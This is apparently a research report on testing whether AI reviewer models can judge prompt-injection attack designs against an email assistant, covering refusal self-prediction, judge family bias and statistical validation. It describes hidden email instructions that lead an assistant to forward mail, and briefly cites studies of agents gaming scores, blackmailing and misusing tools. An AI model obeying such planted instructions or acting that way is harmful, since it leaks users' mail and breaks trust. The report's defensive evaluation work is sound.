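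Bias can lead to many wrong predictions even when sensitivity is high. If d′ stays at 2.93 but c moves to −0.86, Llama's value, the hit rate rises to 99% and the false alarm rate to 27%. The model can separate the two kinds of request as well as before, but it predicts that it would refuse more than a quarter of the requests it actually answers.

The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent, followed by its d′ and c.

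| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Requests it nearly always answered | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Requests it usually answered | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Requests it usually refused | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Requests it nearly always refused | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| d′ | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
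| c | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |

Sonnet 4 and Llama overrated their resistance, but GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and compliance 3 times. Llama was wrong about roughly 31% of the requests it nearly always answered, but its d′ and c imply a false alarm rate of about 22%, so the exact size of its error is unclear. GPT-5.2's mistakes were more balanced (45 and 55), and Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly towards predicting that it would comply.

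Accuracy was much lower, ranging from 55.6% to 78.8%, for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Part of this drop is unavoidable. If a model refuses one in three versions of a request, even someone who knows that exact rate can do no better than predict compliance every time, which is right two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was close to that level, and the Claude models were above it.

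These borderline cases matter most for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until the agent complies. But Gondil could easily have missed rare failures with only about three versions of each request. A model that complies one time in ten would refuse all three versions about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Models' confidence in predicting whether they would refuse a request was a useful guide to accuracy for only some of them. When Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating, which it did for 85.4% of requests, it was right 98.3% of the time. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest rating, which is worse than its overall accuracy. About 80% of GPT-5.2's mistakes came with its highest rating. A team that trusted every confident prediction of refusal would therefore do well with Sonnet 4.5 but badly with Llama.

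The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines part of a request and helps with the rest. When he counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. The distinction would matter a great deal for an agent, since an assistant that declines to forward a private email but sends a summary of it has still leaked the contents.

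Gondil's high accuracy figures do not contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, because he had no generic control. Most of his requests were easy for anyone to classify. He reports that models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle of his five levels of harm and 57% at the level above it. If models always answered the two mildest levels and always refused the most harmful one, a rule that predicted refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4. The models may have been recognising harmful requests in general, with no special insight into themselves.

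More importantly for attack designs, these were plain requests rather than attacks. When a person openly asks for something harmful, the problem is visible and the model only has to decide whether to help. A model could predict its refusals perfectly and still be unable to predict whether it would recognise that the hidden instruction in the email came from an outsider.

Kang and colleagues found that a model diagnoses a failed attack better from inside the run than from a separate session. That advantage depends on what information remains in the session, and it doesn't show that the model could have predicted the failure.

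### Leniency towards related models

A reviewer could favour related models even if it knows no more about them than about others. Earlier research gives some reason to expect this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises studies in which judge models favoured their own text, text from their own family and text from models that behave similarly. Some of those studies link the preference to familiarity, since a judge may prefer text it finds easy to predict.

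According to the same paper, a simple comparison of pass rates can make a difference in quality look like bias. Suppose a Claude judge passes 90% of responses from Claude models and 80% of responses from others. The judge may be lenient toward Claude models, or their responses may be safer. To tell which, researchers have to compare its verdicts with those of other judges on the same responses, or with a reference standard that doesn't depend on any judge.

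*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the responses, including their own. The researchers compared the failure rates each judge gave the different models and saw no strong sign that judges favoured their own family.

A more sensitive analysis did find some leniency. The researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were. When the judge and the response came from the same family, the coefficient for an "unacceptable" verdict was −0.350, which means the odds of that verdict were about 30% lower (e^(−0.350) ≈ 0.70). If a judge would normally reject 30% of responses of a certain quality, it would reject about 23% of equally good responses from its own family.

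The effect is modest and barely changed how the models compared with one another. The regression seems to cover responses from five models, and the only ones that shared a family with a judge came from the judges themselves. It therefore measures how models judge their own responses, and the result may not apply to how one Claude model judges another. The 7,489 verdicts included several on each response, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the very small p-value suggests.

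Other recent work doesn't settle whether models favour their own family when judging safety. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge attacks on eight models acting as mental health counsellors. The judge rated 94.3% of the attacks on GPT-3.5, from the same developer, as successful, while the rates for all eight models ranged from 91.4% to 99.7%. These scores can't reveal favouritism, because they all came from one judge and the models may really have differed in safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, still treats using a model to judge the safety of its own family as a conflict of interest, which is a sensible precaution even if the bias turns out to be small.

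A model reviewing an attack may belong to the same family as the model that designed it, the model under attack, or both. If the reviewer rates familiar text more highly, it might overrate a design written by a model from its own family. It might also underrate an attack on a model from its family if it overestimates how safe that model is. These two biases could partly cancel out when a Claude model reviews an attack that another Claude model designed against a Claude-based assistant, but nobody has measured which would be stronger.

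The best evidence on models' predictions, as opposed to their judgements of finished responses, again comes from Blandfort and Pawar. They asked six models about themselves and about one another by name. Every model denied that any of the named models, including those from other developers, would misuse tools under pressure. Their answers about unnamed agents in general were more varied. In this case, naming a model seems to have prompted a denial whether or not it was related to the model answering, which is hard to explain as favouritism towards related models.

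Naming the model did not make the predictions more accurate either. On the knowledge test, a model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.15 with the results of another named model, and 0.16 with its own results when it was given its own name. These were small models, and stronger reviewers may know more about particular systems. Still, a team would probably lose little by withholding the name of the email assistant's model from most reviewers, as long as it gives them the assistant's tools, defences and past test results.

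*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling material as the judge's own or another model's can shift its judgement in either direction. If a reviewer needs to know the model's name, the team can ask for a second verdict without it in a fresh session and compare the two.

### Why a reviewer might overrate an attack

Flattery and family leniency would make an attack look less dangerous than it is, but other influences, possibly including published alarm about AI agents, would make it look more dangerous. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn their general picture of AI behaviour from text about AI assistants. That text includes many reports of successful attacks and few of failed ones, because failed attacks are rarely newsworthy. A model that learned from it could conclude that almost any hidden instruction works.

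The evidence for this explanation is thin. The models overestimated by 31 points how often agents in general would game a score, a problem researchers discuss widely. But they underestimated this when they saw the exact items, and in both formats they underestimated blackmail, which has also drawn attention. Training text also contains developers' assurances that their models are safe. No experiment here changed how much alarming material a model had read, so the effect of such material on threat assessments is unknown.

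The wording of the request is a more obvious cause. A reviewer asked to explain how an attack could succeed may describe a way even if none exists, just as Cloudflare's models reported nonexistent bugs when asked to look for some. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares standing instructions that tell a model, for example, to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests or to answer only when the evidence supports it. It reports that such instructions mainly change which way a model leans (Gondil's c) and have less effect on how well it distinguishes one case from another (d′).

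As an invented example of how this could affect a review, suppose a reviewer has to predict which of 100 attack designs would work, and 10 of them would. A hit now means correctly recognising a working attack, and a false alarm means predicting success for an attack that would fail. A negative c therefore means the reviewer overrates attacks, whereas in Gondil's study it meant a model overrated its own resistance.

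If the reviewer has a d′ of 1 and no bias, its hit rate is 69% and its false alarm rate is 31%. It approves about 7 working attacks and 28 that would fail. Suppose the team then tells it to look hard for ways each attack could succeed, and its bias, c, shifts from 0 to −0.5 while d′ stays the same. The hit rate rises to 84% and the false alarm rate to 50%, so it approves about 8 working attacks and 45 that would fail. The reviewer has found one more real threat and raised 17 more false alarms, but it is no better at telling them apart.

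An instruction to be sceptical would have the opposite effect, and a team that compares two reviewers with different instructions could mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference in skill.

Because these influences bias the verdict in opposite directions, a team can't assume that a panel's verdict on the email attack is too high or too low. It can at least avoid wording the question in a way that encourages a flattering or alarming answer. The team could ask how many of 100 capable agents with the same tools and defences would send the message, rather than asking the assistant's own model whether it would forward the mail or asking any reviewer to find out how the attack succeeds. It could also accept zero as readily as any other answer.

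## How can a review panel be tested before its verdicts are used?

A team can test a review panel by giving it attack designs whose outcomes the reviewers don't know, then counting how often each kind of verdict is right. Nobody appears to have published such a test for attack designs against agents, but researchers in other fields have developed most of the methods it would need.

### A validation study, step by step

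The team first fixes the question, such as whether the email assistant will send a dummy message to the test address within 20 attempts.

Next, the team collects designs with known outcomes, including plenty that fail. If every attack in the set works, the team can't detect a panel that approves everything. Contrast Security's trial had a similar limitation, because it couldn't show whether reviewers who flagged both control specifications would ever recognise a sound one. The most useful failing designs are near-copies of working ones. For example, the team can take a working email attack, make a second version that fails because the assistant's confirmation click is switched on, and include both. A reviewer that responds only to how dangerous a design sounds will give both the same verdict. Published attacks are less suitable, because the models may have learned the results in training.

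Somebody who won't be rating the designs should then remove the authors' names, earlier ratings and any record of results, and rewrite every design in the same format. Otherwise the working attacks may stand out because their authors described them in more detail.

Each reviewer model assesses each design in a fresh session. At least three experts assess the same designs without seeing the models' answers or one another's. Each model and expert gives a probability that the attack succeeds and, separately, a severity rating that assumes it does. The experts need to predict success too, because a model that predicts badly may still do no worse than the people it would replace.

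After the panel has given all its verdicts, the team runs every design in a closed test environment with invented mail and no connection to real accounts. The team also reruns designs that already have a recorded outcome, since a software update may have changed the result. An attack that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 14%, so the team should record the number of attempts as well as the outcome.

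The team scores the panel's feasibility ratings against the test runs and its severity ratings against the experts' ratings. The two scores are kept separate because good severity ratings could make up for poor feasibility predictions in a combined score. If the team adjusts prompts or voting rules, it should do so on one part of the set and keep the rest for the final test.

### Does the named target change the verdict?

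A paired test can show whether reviewers favor their own model. The team prepares three versions of each design that differ only in the stated target: the reviewer's own model, another developer's model, and an unnamed capable agent, which Blandfort and Pawar used as their control. The reviewer rates each version several times in fresh sessions.

Some models resist attacks better than others, so a difference between the versions isn't necessarily bias. To check, the team has to run the attack on both named models. Suppose a Claude reviewer predicts a 20% success rate against Claude and 50% against GPT, and the measured rates are 35% and 45%. The reviewer predicted a gap of 30 points but the real gap is 10, so it favoured Claude by 20 points. A GPT reviewer should rate the same designs. If it also favours Claude by 20 points, the cause is probably a mistaken belief about Claude that both reviewers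 share, rather than a preference for the reviewer's own model family.

Severity ratings can't be checked against a measured rate, but the team can compare each reviewer's ratings with those of the rest of the panel. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of merchant risk assessment, does this under two conditions that differ in how the work is attributed. It compares each judge's score with the average of the other judges' scores. Including the judge's own score in that average would make every deviation look 20% smaller with five judges and a third smaller with three. A reviewer that differs from the others may still be right.

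### What a verdict is worth when most attacks fail

How far a team can trust a verdict depends on how many of the designs work in the first place. Suppose 20% of designs work, and a reviewer accepts 96% of the working ones but rejects only 25% of the others. Those two rates are typical of the lenient judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for student programs, so they illustrate the problem without measuring it for attacks. With 1,000 designs, the results would be:

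| Verdict | Designs that work (200) | Designs that fail (800) | Share of these verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It works" | 192 | 600 | 24% |
| "It fails" | 8 | 200 | 96% |

An "it works" verdict raises the chance that the attack works only from 20% to 24%. An "it fails" verdict is much more informative, but the reviewer gives it to only 208 designs. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewer's usefulness. This reviewer is right 39% of the time, while one that called every design a failure would be right 80% of the time and never find a working attack.

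If half the designs worked, the same reviewer's "it works" verdicts would be right 56% of the time and its "it fails" verdicts 86%. A test set split evenly between working and failing designs is a sensible way to measure both error rates, but the team then has to recalculate these percentages for the mix it expects in practice, or for several mixes if it doesn't know what to expect.

The team can also correct the panel's estimate of how many designs work. In the example, the reviewer says that 79.2% of them do. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula long used for medical screening tests:

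true share = (share called working + correct rejection rate − 1) / (correct acceptance rate + correct rejection rate − 1)

= (0.792 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.21 = 0.20

The formula recovers the right total but can't identify which designs work. Dividing by 0.21 also makes any error in the numerator almost five times larger. If the team had estimated the reviewer's two rates from 100 working and 100 failing designs, the corrected figure of 20% would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points either way. With 20 working and 180 failing designs, the margin would be about 25 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the reviewer's rate on failing designs. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then labelling more of whichever kind of case adds more uncertainty.

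The formula's denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J and checking whether it differs across the models under evaluation. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

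Jain and colleagues had more success with a correction that also assumes stable error rates. Using human labels for the output of five models, they reduced the largest error in their estimates to 1.2 percentage points, from 2.8 with their minority veto. So the assumption can hold well enough, but a team has to check it. A panel tested on designs written by people may make different errors on designs written by a model, and the panel needs to be tested again if a reviewer or the assistant's model is replaced.

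### How many designs are enough?

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer agrees with the known outcome on 80% of 50 designs, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. The margin falls to 5.5 points with 200 designs and to 5 points with about 246.

In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that even this formula is too optimistic for small samples. With 100 cases, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes. For 40 correct verdicts out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%, close to the range from the formula above.

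The choice of formula matters more when a reviewer gets everything right. If only 10 of the 50 designs work and the reviewer recognises all 10, the usual formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, so the reviewer could still be missing more than a quarter of working attacks.

These calculations also assume that the designs are independent. Fifty wordings of the same email attack are much closer to one test than to fifty, because a reviewer that is wrong about the assistant's permissions will probably misjudge them all. Adding different kinds of attack is better than adding more versions of the same one.

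### Can a model stand in for an expert?

A team can test whether replacing one expert with a model makes severity ratings less consistent. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that draws several human ratings for each item, typically three, replaces one with the model's rating, and compares agreement before and after. The test repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, a model passes if the replacement reliably keeps the increase in disagreement to 10% or less. For example, if the experts' agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

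The test needs at least three human ratings per item, but different experts can rate different items, which helps when no one has time to assess every design. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each used the prompt that suited it best. The second figure probably overstates how often models would pass in practice, because a team wouldn't know the best prompt in advance. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on another kind of rating may still fail on attack designs.

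Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgement for the model to match. A model can also pass by making the same mistakes as the experts, so the test is unsuitable for feasibility, which the team can check by running the attack.

### Do the known remedies help?

Asking for evidence with each score makes a verdict easier to check, but doesn't clearly make it more accurate. In the study by Pan and colleagues, practitioners who checked the CVSS grades found the evidence useful in 275 of the 284 cases where the grade was correct. Where the grade was wrong, the evidence could still be factual but less relevant. When three general models in the same study reasoned before grading instead of giving their evidence afterwards, their average F1 scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Showing them examples of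 graded flaws raised the scores of all three.

A validation study can also test the evidence a model gives for its verdicts. Experts could check some verdicts with the evidence and others without it, with wrong verdicts in both groups. The evidence is misleading if experts miss more of the wrong verdicts when they can see it.

Weighting reviewers by their agreement with people has given a small improvement. For the child-safety benchmark CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues combined three models' scores from 1 to 5, weighting Claude Opus 4.6 at 70%, GPT-5.4 at 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5%. They counted responses with a combined score of at least 1.7 as unacceptable. The panel's kappa with the human labels was 0.55, compared with 0.50 when the models had equal weights. The kappa between two parents was 0.52. The researchers seem to have calculated the 0.55 on the same labels they used to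 choose the weights, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

These weights also make the panel close to a single judge. If Opus gives a response 2 and the others give it 1, the total is exactly 1.7 and the panel rejects it. Gemini can't cause a rejection alone, even by giving a 5. Judges in this benchmark were slightly lenient towards their own responses, so a similar weighting could be a poor choice for reviewing attacks on a Claude-based assistant.

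Scoring each objection in a review reveals problems that the final verdict doesn't show. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) tested four AI systems for reviewing scientific papers, in six configurations, on 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers. Jin matched each AI objection to the human reviewers' objections and recorded whether it had counted as a reason for rejection in the official decision.

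Most single-agent systems marked 25% to 55% of their objections to accepted papers as decisive. One found 68% of the decisive problems in rejected papers, but it labeled a similar share of its objections decisive whether the paper had been accepted (49%) or rejected (52%). It identified real problems but did not assess how much they mattered. In another case, three systems correctly rejected the same paper, though one had found three of the decisive problems and another had found none.

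The percentages are rough. For most systems, Jin had to infer from the text which objections were decisive, and a paper's acceptance doesn't prove that it had no serious flaws. Models also helped match the AI objections to the human ones. Many of the AI objections without a match appeared to be legitimate, so a team shouldn't automatically count an unexpected objection as an error.

The method suits attack designs because the team often knows why an attack fails. Suppose the confirmation click stops the email attack. One reviewer says the attack fails because of the click, and another says the assistant would recognise the hidden instruction. Both correctly predict that the attack fails, but the second reviewer may wrongly call the assistant safe when the click is no longer required. The team should list the known obstacles for each design before the review and count how many each reviewer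 finds.

### When a reviewer refuses

A validation study should treat refusals as missing data. Agarwal encountered only six, but the refused work included scoring severity and running demonstrations, both of which such a study needs. He recommends stating in the task that the work is authorised and passing this on to any agents that do part of it.

Even a few refusals can distort the results if reviewers tend to refuse the most convincing attacks. Suppose a reviewer refuses 10 of 100 designs and is right about 72 of the other 90. Its accuracy is 80% on the designs it judged, but across all 100 it could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on how it would have judged the 10 it refused. The team should report that range, along with separate refusal rates for working and failing designs.

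Missing answers can also distort a majority vote. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable, and the largest error in the majority vote's estimates was 14.8 percentage points. After the researchers repaired the records so that only 3.5% were missing, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. Most of the vote's apparent failure came from answers in the wrong format, which a team can often fix by asking the judges again.

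### What a published review should disclose

Readers need enough detail to tell a tested verdict from an opinion, and to judge whether the results apply to their own agent.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, settings and tools, for the reviewers and the target |
| Dates | When the reviews and tests took place |
| Prompts | The full instructions and everything each reviewer could read |
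| Rounds | First verdicts, later changes and any new information between rounds |
| Dissent | Each minority verdict, its reasons and how the team resolved it |
| Missing verdicts | Refusals and unusable answers, for working and failing designs |
| Combined verdicts | Voting rules, weights and thresholds, and the data used to choose them |
| Tests | Which designs the team ran, where, how many times and with what result |
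| Accuracy | Both error rates with their margins, and the assumed share of working designs |

A team may not be able to publish everything safely. Agarwal published his rules and procedure but is withholding the logs of individual cases until the flaws involved can be made public. A team can similarly publish its counts without the wording of an attack, and let an outside researcher inspect the withheld material in private.

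Dissent needs particular care because a summary can easily present a split panel's views as a single confident verdict. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose that somebody independent should check the support for any important judgement before it can influence a decision, and that influential judgements that turn out to be poorly supported should stay on the record. Their paper is about academic publishing and doesn't test the proposal, but adopting it here would take little effort. If a team dismisses the email attack because of the confirmation click and the attack later works, the record should still show who dismissed it and why.
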